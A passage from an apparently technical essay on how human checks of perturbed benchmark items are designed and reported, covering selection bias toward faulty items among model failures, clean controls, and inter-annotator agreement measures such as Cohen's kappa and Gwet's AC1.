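Most earlier human checks of these attacks were small. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 15 papers that had introduced attacks. Eight used between two and six people, one used 20, and one used 297. Three had no human evaluation, and the number of participants was not available for the other two.

Dyrmishi and colleagues consider the conclusions of those smaller studies overly optimistic. In *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), three annotators labelled 85% of attacked film reviews correctly, compared with 71.1% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. The difference seems to support their view, but a small panel makes a rate less reliable without necessarily making it too high, and the texts also differed. A long review usually gives readers more clues to its sentiment than a text of 50 words or fewer.

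The results for TextFooler, another of the nine attacks, show how many things can vary at once. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced the attack, and *AdvExpander* (2020) compared it with a newer one.

| Study | Texts | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is BERT Really Robust?* | Film reviews | Human labels for attacked and original texts that agree | 92% |
| *Is BERT Really Robust?* | Sentence pairs | The same | 85% |
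| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Film and business reviews | Individual labels that match the dataset's label | 85.9% |
| *AdvExpander* | Question pairs | Majority labels, from three workers, that match the dataset's label | 71.5% |

Much of the gap between the first and last rows probably comes from differences between the texts. A film review often expresses its sentiment several times, so the sentiment can stay clear despite a few bad synonyms. When the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, a single word can change the answer. In one example from *AdvExpander*, TextFooler changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

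Keeping the label is also a weaker condition than keeping the meaning. Elsewhere in their questionnaire, Dyrmishi and colleagues showed people the original and attacked reviews together and asked them to rate whether the meaning had survived, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The Kuleshov attack scored only 2.09, although people had labelled 86.8% of its reviews correctly. A review can remain negative after losing most of its details, but a reader could no longer answer questions about those details. High label accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation is safe for reading comprehension passages.

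### Showing validators the original or the answer

Many checks ask validators to compare the two versions of an item. In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added coherent but irrelevant sentences to multiple-choice questions to find ones that made a model fail. Five computer science undergraduates then judged 800 pairs, 200 from each of four datasets. For each pair, they answered one yes-or-no question about whether the two versions were semantically equivalent and another about whether the answer had stayed the same.

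| Dataset | Equivalent | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| OpenbookQA | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| MMLU | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 94.0% | 99.0% |

The second rate is higher on every dataset because a question's meaning can change while its answer stays the same. The second rate is the relevant one for a robustness test. But the students did not have to answer the questions, so their task was easier than the blind reading that Wu and colleagues required.

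An example from the paper shows the difference. The original question is how drinking coffee affects your growth, and the gold answer is that it does not. The perturbed version begins with studies suggesting that too much caffeine in adolescence may interfere with bone density and so affect growth. Someone who sees both versions will recognize the same question in the longer text and can reasonably answer yes twice, but someone given only the perturbed version has to choose an answer and might well decide that coffee stunts growth. The language model Phi-3.5-mini gave much the same answer.

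The losses that Huang and colleagues report are too large for the validators' task to explain entirely. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 22.0%, while the students thought the answer had changed in 9% of the pairs. Even if a blind check had rejected three times as many pairs, most of the drop would remain. In a study reporting a drop of five points, the choice of task could determine whether there was any effect.

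Seeing the original can raise the pass rate. A validator can use it to decipher a misspelled or missing word that a blind reader would have to guess. The two texts also look alike, which can hide a change in meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticizes studies that asked people to rate the "similarity" of two sentences, because people may call sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words matter. For example, "Denver won the game" and "Denver lost the game" differ by only one word. The paper proposes asking people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that the meaning is preserved, and accepting a perturbation if its average score reaches a threshold. This is a better question, but the threshold is another pass rule, so the result will depend on where the researchers set it.

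Showing validators the gold answer has a similar effect, because agreeing with a plausible answer is easier than finding it. Kaushik and colleagues asked their validators whether each question was answerable and whether its answer was correctly labelled. A validator who would have highlighted a different span might accept the given one as good enough. This is sometimes right, since a passage can support two answers, and a check that hid the gold answer would then reject a sound item. But a validator in a hurry can also approve everything.

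Showing people the original text doesn't always shift their judgements in the same direction. When Dyrmishi and colleagues showed people only the attacked texts and asked about grammar errors, BERT-Attack had the lowest error rate of the nine attacks (23.7%) and CLARE the highest (53.8%). When people also saw the original and judged whether the attack had added errors, the order of these two reversed, with 55.4% for BERT-Attack and 16.4% for CLARE. The two tasks used different texts and slightly different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the reversal would be surprising if seeing the original made no difference to people's judgements.

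People who alter a text have also seen the original, and they can be poor judges of the result. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced words to fool a sentiment classifier while trying to keep the sentiment the same. Other crowdworkers labelled the rewrites that had fooled the classifier, and only 58% still had the intended sentiment. Familiarity with the original is unlikely to be the only reason, because the writers were also trying to fool a model.

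Comparison is still the usual method in recent work. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) showed three experts pairs of original and perturbed questions and asked whether the change had altered or removed crucial information, so that the gold answer no longer reliably answered the question. This is closer to testing human answerability than asking whether the two versions are similar. The experts judged 35 items for each combination of six benchmarks and four perturbations, such as typos and deleted words.

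The reported result, that 99.8% of perturbed questions keep all crucial information, comes from GPT-5, not from these experts. GPT-5 judged 2,400 items and rejected five. Romanou and colleagues do not give the experts' pass rate, but they report that the experts and GPT-5 agreed on 94.0% of judgements. Unless GPT-5 rejected a much larger share of the experts' items than of items in general, nearly all the disagreements must be items that it accepted and the experts rejected. The experts' pass rate was therefore probably nearer 94%, which is still high but means that about 1 item in 17 was faulty, rather than 1 in 500.

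*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) split 1,072 pairs of question wordings among five annotators, who judged whether the two wordings in each pair "ask the exact same thing". Their judgements agreed with an automatic filter's on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs. Only one person judged each pair, so we can't tell how often two annotators would have agreed with each other.

A comparison task can also include a control. In a separate check of paraphrase quality, Romanou and colleagues made about 5% of the items deliberately poor paraphrases, to make sure that the experts used the whole rating scale. The same method would work for judgements of answerability. If validators approve pairs in which the answer has definitely changed, their approval of the other pairs is only weak evidence that those answers stayed the same.

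### Which rates can be compared

Comparisons are safest within a single study that keeps the task, the pass rule, the kind of validator and the way of choosing items the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues' ranking of the nine attacks meets these conditions, at least where the differences are large. The decline across Bartolo and colleagues' three datasets also meets them as a measure of how often people recover the writer's answer, but it does not measure how many questions are faulty.

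When studies use the same task, the drop from a clean control is a more informative comparison than the raw rate, because it removes some of the difference in skill and care between their validators. The drops are not comparable when the tasks differ. Si and colleagues found 100% correct answers on their original questions and 92% on their perturbed ones, counting rejected questions as failures, which is a drop of 8 points. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 88.78% and 71.86%, a drop of about 17 points. The same damage affects a choice among four answers differently from a choice between two sentiment labels, so these results do not show that word replacement damages text twice as much as the methods of Si and colleagues.

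Any item that passes a majority rule also passes the one-of-three rule, so the difference in rules cannot explain a higher score under the majority rule. The 210 cases that Wu and colleagues checked under a majority rule would have scored at least 86% under the one-of-three rule, which is above the 82.63% for questions written against RoBERTa. Sampling error could still explain that gap, and the two studies matched answers differently. The 87.95% for BiDAF may be higher than 86% only because of the more lenient rule.

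It makes no sense to rank the 99.8% from a model comparing pairs, the 98% from annotators who could reject a question, the 86% from students reading blind and the 72% from people choosing a label. But if two studies used the same task and published each validator's answers, anyone can apply the same pass rule to both and compare the results directly.

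## Why choosing items that models fail collects faulty items

Validity rates also depend on which items the validators see. Wu and colleagues showed their validators only items that a model had failed, and such a sample contains a higher proportion of faulty items than the full test. An item is faulty if its gold answer is wrong or its question is too broken to have a right answer, and a model that reads the passage correctly will usually be marked wrong on it.

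### The arithmetic

Suppose that a share p of the items in a test is faulty, and that a model misses every faulty item and misses sound ones at a rate e. Then p of all items are faulty and missed, and (1 − p)e are sound and missed. The faulty share of the failures is

p / (p + (1 − p)e)

The table applies this to a test of 2,000 items, of which 100 are faulty (p = 5%).

| Sound items missed (e) | Failures on sound items | Failures on faulty items | Faulty share of failures |
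|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 380 | 100 | 21% |
| 5% | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 1% | 19 | 100 | 84% |

Stronger models make the problem worse because they miss fewer of the 1,900 sound items, while the 100 faulty ones stay faulty. For nine in ten of the items missed by the strongest model in the table to be sound, at most about one item in 900 could be faulty, and few datasets are that clean. This may partly explain why fewer of Bartolo and colleagues' questions passed the human check when the writers faced a stronger model.

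Models don't miss every faulty item. If they miss a share m of them, the formula becomes pm / (pm + (1 − p)e). The odds that a failed item is faulty are then the odds for the whole test, p/(1 − p), multiplied by m/e. For a model that misses half the faulty items and 5% of the sound ones, the odds are ten times higher among the items it fails than in the whole test. If 5% of the test is faulty, about 34% of the items that model fails are faulty.

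### Audits of what strong models get wrong

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) searched for faulty items in fifteen older tests that models had nearly mastered. They gave the questions to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong gold answers, removed bad questions, and called the cleaned tests "platinum benchmarks".

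Removing 86 of 250 SQuAD 2.0 questions and correcting 4 others reduced the average model's errors from 56.2 to 9.9, so 82% of the errors had come from faults in the test. The share was 91% for HotpotQA and 77% for DROP. One removed SQuAD question was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker had made by changing "is" to "isn't".

Vendrow and colleagues set a strict standard, and not all 86 had a wrong gold answer. Most of the problems in the reading tests were open-ended questions with too many acceptable answers to list. But their search could not find a faulty question if every model had given the recorded answer.

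Their counts also give a rough value for m. Cleaning SQuAD 2.0 affected 90 questions and removed about 46 errors per model, so the average model had missed only about half of the flawed questions. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 27 of 300 questions were flawed, and cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2. The average model had therefore missed fewer than one in five of the flawed questions, perhaps because it inferred the intended meaning of badly worded problems or had memorized the recorded answers. Flawed questions still caused 48% of the errors, because the models missed only about 2% of the sound ones.

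Models also get some valid questions wrong. In the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, only 10% of the errors came from flawed questions. Vendrow and colleagues removed 5 of its 200 questions, and the models still missed about 8% of the rest.

These audits start from failures, so they cannot give an unbiased estimate of p. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) uses a random sample instead. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 14 experts reviewed 100 questions from each to create a corrected subset called MMLU-Redux. The paper estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, but in virology 57% of the sampled questions were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% in virology overall and 91% on the questions that the experts considered sound. If 57% of all the virology questions are faulty, about 90% of its errors in that subject were on faulty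 questions.

GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when Gema and colleagues left out the faulty questions. Leaving them out could lower the score that much only if more than 80% of the subject's questions were faulty, so the two scores probably differ for some other reason.

The effect also appears outside exams and reading tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems in which a model has to fix a reported issue, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three experts vetted each problem in 2024, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems were faulty.

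OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

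The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with. In the whole benchmark, 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are known to be faulty, which is above Epoch AI's estimate.

OpenAI also found that a later model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Memorization lowers m, so fewer of the model's failures are on faulty items, but it also inflates the model's score. Gema and colleagues suspect memorization in professional law and formal logic too, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the others.

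### Requiring a right answer on the original

Robustness studies often count a failure only if the model answered the original item correctly. This rule excludes many items that were faulty from the start, because a model that misses the gold answer both times isn't counted as failing, but it cannot exclude items that the perturbation made faulty. On those items, the model answers the original correctly, reads the changed passage correctly, and is still marked wrong.

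In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, 40 are faulty from the start, perturbation makes another 10 faulty, and 950 are sound. A model misses all 50 faulty items. It also misses 57 sound items after perturbation, including 38 that it had already missed in their original form. Of its 107 failures, 50 are faulty items (47%). Requiring that the model answered the original item correctly leaves 29 failures, of which 10 are faulty items (34%).

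Lucky matches with wrong gold answers can cancel this improvement. Suppose the gold answer is "unanswerable" but the passage does contain an answer. A model that overlooks the answer will abstain and get credit for it. If a small edit then leads the model to notice the answer, it will be marked wrong even though it read the passage better. If this model matches 8 of the 40 wrong gold answers by luck and loses 6 of those matches after the perturbation, 16 of its 35 qualifying failures are faulty. That is 46%, the same share as without the requirement.

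Lucky matches matter more when a reversal by any one of many models is enough to select an item, as with Wu and colleagues' 16 models. If each model has a 5% chance of a lucky reversal on an item that was faulty from the start, and the models behave independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The real figure is probably lower, since similar models tend to make similar mistakes. The rule also lets in more sound items, so the faulty share needn't rise. But one model's success on the original is poor evidence that the original was sound, and success by most of the 16 would be much better evidence.

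In one of the 85 cases in which models improved, a BERT model's answer changed even though the edit had no bearing on the question. The question asks for a fourth possible source of tumor antigens, but the passage gives only three. The model wrongly named the third when given the original passage, then correctly abstained after an editor lengthened the passage's list of cancers caused by a virus.

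The search that produced the two challenge sets adds another round of selection, because it kept whichever direction of each edit gave more failures. One item with a wrong gold answer can add as many as 16 failures to that count, so the search tends to keep the version with the wrong gold answer.

### The clean control

To separate the effects of a perturbation from faults that were already there, researchers can also run the human check on the original passages. They should use the same instructions and pass rule but different people, because anyone who has answered one version will remember it when answering the other.

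| Original | Perturbed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The item is sound |
| Pass | Fail | The perturbation made the item faulty or harder |
| Fail | Fail | The item was faulty or very hard from the start |
| Fail | Pass | People slipped on the original, or the edit repaired the item |

People make slips, so the pair of results for a single item proves little, and the totals across items are more informative. If about as many items go from fail to pass as from pass to fail, there is no evidence that the perturbation did any damage overall.

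The control has to use the items that the researchers selected, because a random sample of SQuAD questions would be easier than a collection of model failures. It also has to include all 210 originals. Wu and colleagues blamed 26 of their 29 rejected items on the questions themselves, but showing new people only those 29 original passages would not test this fairly. Some of the 29 probably failed because the first annotators made mistakes. New people would pass the originals of those items, and researchers would wrongly blame the edits. Checking all 210 originals with two annotators each would have cost £168 at the rate the study paid, plus a few pounds for settling disagreements.

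### The distractor sentences of 2017

Jia and Liang included a control of this kind in one of the earliest robustness tests for reading comprehension. Three crowdworkers answered each item, original or altered, by copying text from the paragraph. The researchers used the majority answer, or picked one at random if all three differed.

Five workers edited each added sentence and three others screened the results, which left up to five approved sentences per question. The main version of the test tried all of them on the system being tested and kept the one that produced the worst answer. The other version used one chosen at random. The last column below averages the published scores of the 16 systems.

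| Test items | People's F1 | Systems' average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6 | 75.4 |
| One approved sentence, chosen at random | 89.2 | 46.6 |
| The worst of up to five sentences | 79.5 | 36.4 |

Most of the 13.1-point drop in people's score on the main version comes from the scoring. Jia and Liang scored people as they scored the systems, by taking the worst result across the variants of each question. Even without added sentences, five groups answering the same question would have five chances to slip. If each group failed 7.4% of the time, roughly the shortfall on the originals, and the failures were independent, all five would succeed only 0.926⁵, or 68%, of the time. The actual score of 79.5 is higher, presumably because many questions had fewer than five variants and people tend to slip on the same hard questions.

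Jia and Liang therefore consider the random version a better test of people, who lost only 3.4 points on it. On the questions that people had answered correctly at first and then missed on the main version, only 27.3% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely. The fairest comparison is a loss of 3.4 points for people against about 29 for the systems, which is still a very large gap.

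The weakness of the systems also helps explain why Jia and Liang found only one faulty item in 100 failures. If the system they checked missed about 60% of the sound items, by the formula only about 0.6% of all the items were faulty. If a model missed just 1% of the sound items in the same test, about 38% of its failures would be faulty items.

Wu and colleagues' 28% validity rate for added sentences need not conflict with these results, because their 50 items were ones that GPT-3.5 had failed, while the 89.2 figure comes from items that were not chosen for difficulty. Suppose GPT-3.5 newly failed 12 of every 100 items with an added sentence. At a validity rate of 28%, about 9 of those 12 would be invalid. If the other 88, which nobody checked, were all valid, the rate for the whole test would be 91%.

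The tests also differed. Wu and colleagues put the added sentence at the start of the passage, while Jia and Liang put it at the end, partly because readers expect a paragraph to open with its topic. When no sentence survived their screening, Jia and Liang used the original item unchanged, which raises all scores.

The option to leave an answer blank probably also matters. Jia and Liang's workers always had to copy something, whereas the students in the later study could abstain. Tran and colleagues found that this option makes a large difference to models. RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD 2.0, lost 26.8 points when they added misleading sentences to answerable questions, but only 16.4 when they forced it to answer. People who are unsure how to interpret a strange sentence may also abstain when they shouldn't.

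### Correcting a reported loss

GPT-4o answered 218 of the 234 questions in the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set correctly before the edits (93.16%) and 201 after them (85.9%), a net loss of 17. If a share v of the lost answers were on valid items, the corrected loss is 17v.

| Validity of the lost answers (v) | Corrected loss in questions | In percentage points | Relative to the original score |
|---|---|---|---|
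| 100% | 17 | 7.3 | 7.8% |
| 86% | 14.6 | 6.2 | 6.7% |
| 28% | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.2% |

The rates of 86% for Wikipedia edits and 28% for added sentences come from Wu and colleagues. This set has no added sentences, so the last row only illustrates how large a correction could be.

This calculation treats every item that people failed as faulty, although some may only have been hard. It also assumes that the items GPT-4o gained were as likely to be valid as the ones it lost. GPT-4o missed 16 of the original items, so it could have gained up to 16. The net loss of 17 could therefore mean 17 losses and no gains, or 25 losses and 8 gains. In the second case, if all 8 gains were on valid items and 86% of the losses were, the corrected loss would be 25 × 0.86 − 8 = 13.5 questions. If only 28% of the losses were on valid items, it would be 25 × 0.28 − 8 = −1, a net gain of one question.

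The most doubtful assumption is that v applies to GPT-4o's failures. The 86% comes from items that encoder models failed, and the challenge set consists entirely of such items. The 86% is therefore closer to an estimate for the whole set, which would mean that about 33 of the 234 items are faulty. GPT-4o also got 33 of the edited items wrong. If it misses every faulty item, these could be the same 33, and faulty items would account for the entire loss.

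By the same reasoning, the fault rate for the whole set cannot plausibly be 28%. At that rate, about 168 items would be faulty, and GPT-4o would have to match the gold answer on at least 135 of them.

Even 86% is probably too low for this set, because all of its questions are answerable. Among the 210 checked cases, people probably failed at most 3% of the answerable questions. At that rate, about 7 of the 234 items are faulty. Even if all 7 were among GPT-4o's losses, its net loss would still be 10 questions, or 4.3 points.

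## How agreement is measured, and when a low coefficient misleads

A validity rate depends partly on who checked the items, since other annotators might have passed different ones. Researchers therefore have at least two people check the same items and report how much they agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators reach the same result. It can be high by chance alone, since two annotators who each pass 90% of items will agree on about 82% of them even if their decisions are unrelated.

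Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

### A worked example

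For 50 HotpotQA questions, Wu and colleagues report a validity rate of 88% and a kappa of 0.60, but not the individual scores. This invented table comes close to those figures.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 42 | 2 | 44 |
| A fails | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 44 | 6 | 50 |

The annotators agree on 42 + 4 = 46 of the 50 items, so observed agreement is 0.92. Each passes 88% of the items and fails 12%. If their scores were unrelated, both would pass an item 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4% of the time, so expected agreement is the sum, 0.789. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or 0.62.

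Chance agreement is how often the results of annotators A and B would match if each kept their own pass rate but A's passes were unrelated to B's. This does not assume that either annotator is guessing.

### More than two annotators

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two of three annotators pass an item, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the item contributes 1/3. The observed agreement is the average over all items, and the expected agreement is calculated from the pass rate pooled across all annotators. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which ten analysts watched recorded family discussions and labelled 40 statements as spoken in the role of adult, parent or child. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.43.

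Fleiss' method needs the same number of annotators for every item, but Krippendorff's alpha does not. Alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), and it can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.644 for a set of texts in which three people labelled 30 and two people labelled another 120.

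James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when two annotators assign unordered categories and no labels are missing. This is a mistake, because alpha pools the annotators' pass rates while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate. Suppose A passes 80 of 100 items, and B passes 50 of those 80 and no others. They agree on 70 items, which gives a kappa of 0.40 and an alpha of 0.34.

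### Where the verbal labels come from

Papers often translate a coefficient into words using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, but they still recommended them as a guide.

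Other scales use different cutoffs or labels. Bland prefers one by Douglas Altman that calls 0.61 to 0.80 "good" and has "very good" as its top label, because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grades. Landis and Koch would call that "moderate", but it is below the level that Krippendorff considers reliable. The average grade of a panel was much more stable, with a reliability of 0.802 on a related measure. A coefficient for individual annotators can therefore understate how repeatable a group's verdict is.

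### The base-rate effect

Kappa also depends on the base rate, which in a validity check is the share of items that pass. The more lopsided the results, the more agreement is expected by chance, so the same raw agreement gives a lower kappa. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990). In one of Bland's examples, 94 schoolchildren said whether they had ever smoked, first in a questionnaire and then in an interview. The two answers matched for 91.5% of the children, and kappa was 0.80. The HotpotQA table above has almost the same raw agreement, but its kappa is only 0.62 because 88% of its scores were passes, while about 69% of the children's answers were "yes".

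A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let p be the share of items that are truly valid, and let q be the probability that an annotator judges any item correctly. If the annotators' mistakes are independent, Bland gives kappa as

κ = p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

If two annotators each label an item correctly with probability q = 0.95, and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of items whatever share of the items is valid. But kappa falls from 0.81 when half the items are valid to 0.64 when 88% are and 0.25 when 98% are.

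The lowest of these values is informative, though it looks absurd for such careful annotators. When only 2% of items are faulty, each annotator rejects about 7% of items, and nearly three quarters of those rejected are sound. The two annotators' lists of rejected items will therefore have little in common. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to delete the faulty items, but not for one who only wants to know whether most items are valid.

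Selecting items that models fail raises kappa for the same reason. If 14% of the selected items are faulty but only 2% of all test items are, these annotators would have a kappa of 0.67 on the selected items and 0.25 on the whole test. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that nonrandom sampling can substantially bias an estimate of agreement.

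Kappa is uninformative when one annotator gives every item the same rating. If annotator B passes every item, observed and expected agreement both equal annotator A's pass rate, so kappa is 0 whether A passes a few items or nearly all of them. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026). In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, and kappa was 0.00. The paper also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which they agreed on all 14, but the formula gives 1 if the ratings varied across models and 0/0, which is undefined, if they didn't.

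Researchers can also be too quick to blame a low coefficient on the base rate. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners whether a search tool had found relevant test questions. In one group of searches, the average relevance was 0.96 out of 1 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.10, as one might expect from such lopsided ratings. In another group, the average was 0.70, but kappa was still only 0.13. Diddee and colleagues found that people mostly disagreed about whether a question was relevant or partially relevant, which is a mild but real disagreement.

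### Proposed remedies

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) separated the base rate from a second influence, which they called bias, meaning that one annotator passes more items than the other. Their prevalence index, PI, is the difference between the number of joint passes and joint failures, divided by the number of items. Their bias index, BI, is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, also divided by the number of items. If P is observed agreement, then

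κ = (2P − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

In the HotpotQA table, PI is (42 − 4)/50 = 0.76 and BI is 0, so the formula again gives a kappa of 0.62. The formula also explains a second paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti noticed, that bias can raise kappa. In the earlier example, where B passed 50 of A's 80 items, kappa was 0.40. If the joint passes and failures stayed the same but each annotator passed 15 items that the other failed, kappa would fall to 0.34.

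Setting both indices to zero leaves 2P − 1, known as the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa. It is 0.84 for the HotpotQA table. This is raw agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information to the raw figure of 92%.

Gwet's AC1 defines chance agreement differently. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that annotators classify some items correctly and with certainty, and others at random. Chance agreement can occur only when at least one annotator is choosing at random, and then they agree half the time. Gwet estimates the probability of such random choice as 4r(1 − r), where r is the average pass rate, so expected chance agreement is 2r(1 − r). In Gwet's example, two raters give 118 of 125 people the same positive label and disagree on the other seven. Agreement is 94.4% and AC1 is 0.94, whereas Cohen's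 kappa is slightly negative.

However, the raters in that example never agree on a negative case. Kappa is low because there is no sign that they can identify this rare category. AC1 is high because they agree on the common category, so a high AC1 does not show that they can identify the rare one.

AC1 can also be high when two sets of ratings are unrelated. Bland describes an observer who says "no" to every case and a colleague who says "no" to 80% of them. Kappa is 0, but AC1 would be 0.76. Gwet assumes that careless raters answer as if tossing a coin, but a bored validator may give the same answer every time.

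AC1 also depends on the base rate. For the annotators who are right 95% of the time, it rises from 0.81 when half the items are valid to 0.89 when 98% are. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 once one outcome accounts for more than about 60% of cases, but by Bland's formula kappa has fallen only from 0.81 to 0.80 at that point.

Because kappa and AC1 behave so differently, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against comparing their values or applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1. Papers apply these labels to AC1 anyway, including *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test for video models, which describes its agreement as substantial to near-perfect. For its surgery videos, raw agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782. If both annotators accepted about the same share of items, kappa would be only about 0.2, on the border between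 slight and fair.

### Working the published figures backwards

Wu and colleagues give validity rates and kappas but no raw agreement. It can be estimated by assuming that both annotators' pass rates equal the validity rate, v. Expected agreement is then v² + (1 − v)², and the formula for kappa rearranges to

observed = 1 − (1 − κ) × 2v(1 − v)

For HotpotQA this gives a raw agreement of 1 − 0.40 × 0.211, or about 92%. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* provides a test of the method because it reports both kappa and AC1 for one set of yes-or-no answers, 11.8% of them "yes". The kappa of 0.411 and the AC1 of 0.846 imply the same raw agreement, 88%.

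The last column below shows what kappa would be if the annotators agreed just as often but 57% of the items were valid, as in the synthetic set.

| Items | Valid | Kappa | Implied raw agreement | Kappa if 57% were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 86% | 0.77 | 95% | 0.89 |
| HotpotQA | 88% | 0.60 | 92% | 0.83 |
| Synthetic perturbations | 57% | 0.81 | 91% | 0.81 |
| TyDi QA | 87.5% | 0.52 | 90% | 0.79 |
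| DROP | 85.7% | 0.46 | 87% | 0.73 |
| BoolQ | 72% | 0.54 | 81% | 0.62 |

On the Landis and Koch scale, the synthetic result would be "almost perfect" and the HotpotQA result "moderate", although the annotators agreed about equally often on both. The base rate accounts for the difference.

The base rate alone does not explain DROP's low kappa. SQuAD 2.0 has nearly the same validity rate, but annotators disagreed on about 13% of the DROP items and 5% of the SQuAD items. BoolQ has the lowest agreement of all, but 72% of its items are valid, so its base rate lowers kappa only a little. Whatever the cause, annotators disagreed more often on DROP and BoolQ.

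High raw agreement also has limits. In the invented HotpotQA table, eight items failed at least one annotator's check, but only four failed both. The validity rate must lie between 84% and 92%, however a third person decides the four disputed items, so the general conclusion is safe, but the list of faulty items is much less certain.

Equal pass rates are only an assumption, and the third annotator's decisions affect the validity rate. If the third annotator had passed every disputed item, or failed every one, the implied agreement could range from 88% to 94% for HotpotQA and from 78% to 85% for BoolQ. These ranges don't overlap, so HotpotQA's higher implied agreement doesn't depend on the assumption.

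### Kappa on 50 items

Samples of 50 leave kappa very uncertain. In the HotpotQA table, if A had passed one of the four items that both annotators failed, kappa would have dropped from 0.62 to 0.49. If A had instead failed one of the two items that only A passed, kappa would have risen to 0.73.

Bland gives an approximate standard error for kappa, where P is observed agreement, E is expected agreement and n is the number of items:

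√[P(1 − P) / (n(1 − E)²)]

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the coefficient. With the reconstructed figures, it runs from about 0.24 to 0.96 for HotpotQA and from 0.27 to 0.81 for BoolQ. The HotpotQA interval is especially rough, because Bland advises more than about five disagreements and there were probably only four. The interval is 0.64 to 0.90 for the 210 SQuAD items and 0.77 to 0.85 for the 800 synthetic items.

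The gap between 0.60 for HotpotQA and 0.54 for BoolQ is therefore not evidence of a real difference. Even the gap between 0.77 for SQuAD and 0.54 for BoolQ could be sampling error, although the difference in raw agreement is harder to explain that way. James considers intervals essential, but Wu and colleagues report none. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports them and also recalculates alpha with each annotator left out in turn.

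### Same score, same answer, same judgement

Wu and colleagues calculated kappa from the annotators' scores, so it measures whether the scores agree, not whether two annotators gave the same answer or both thought the question could be answered. One of the paper's questions, about a Goldman Sachs CEO who attended the University of Chicago, shows how annotators can agree in one of these ways but not another. The gold answer is Jon Corzine, but the edited passage also names two former chief operating officers of the bank, Jon Winkelried and Andrew Alper. The responses below are invented.

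| A's response | B's response | Same score? | Same answer? | Same view of answerability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corzine | Corzine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Winkelried | Winkelried | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Winkelried | Alper | Yes | No | Yes |
| Winkelried | Blank | Yes | No | No |
| Corzine | Alper | No | No | Yes |

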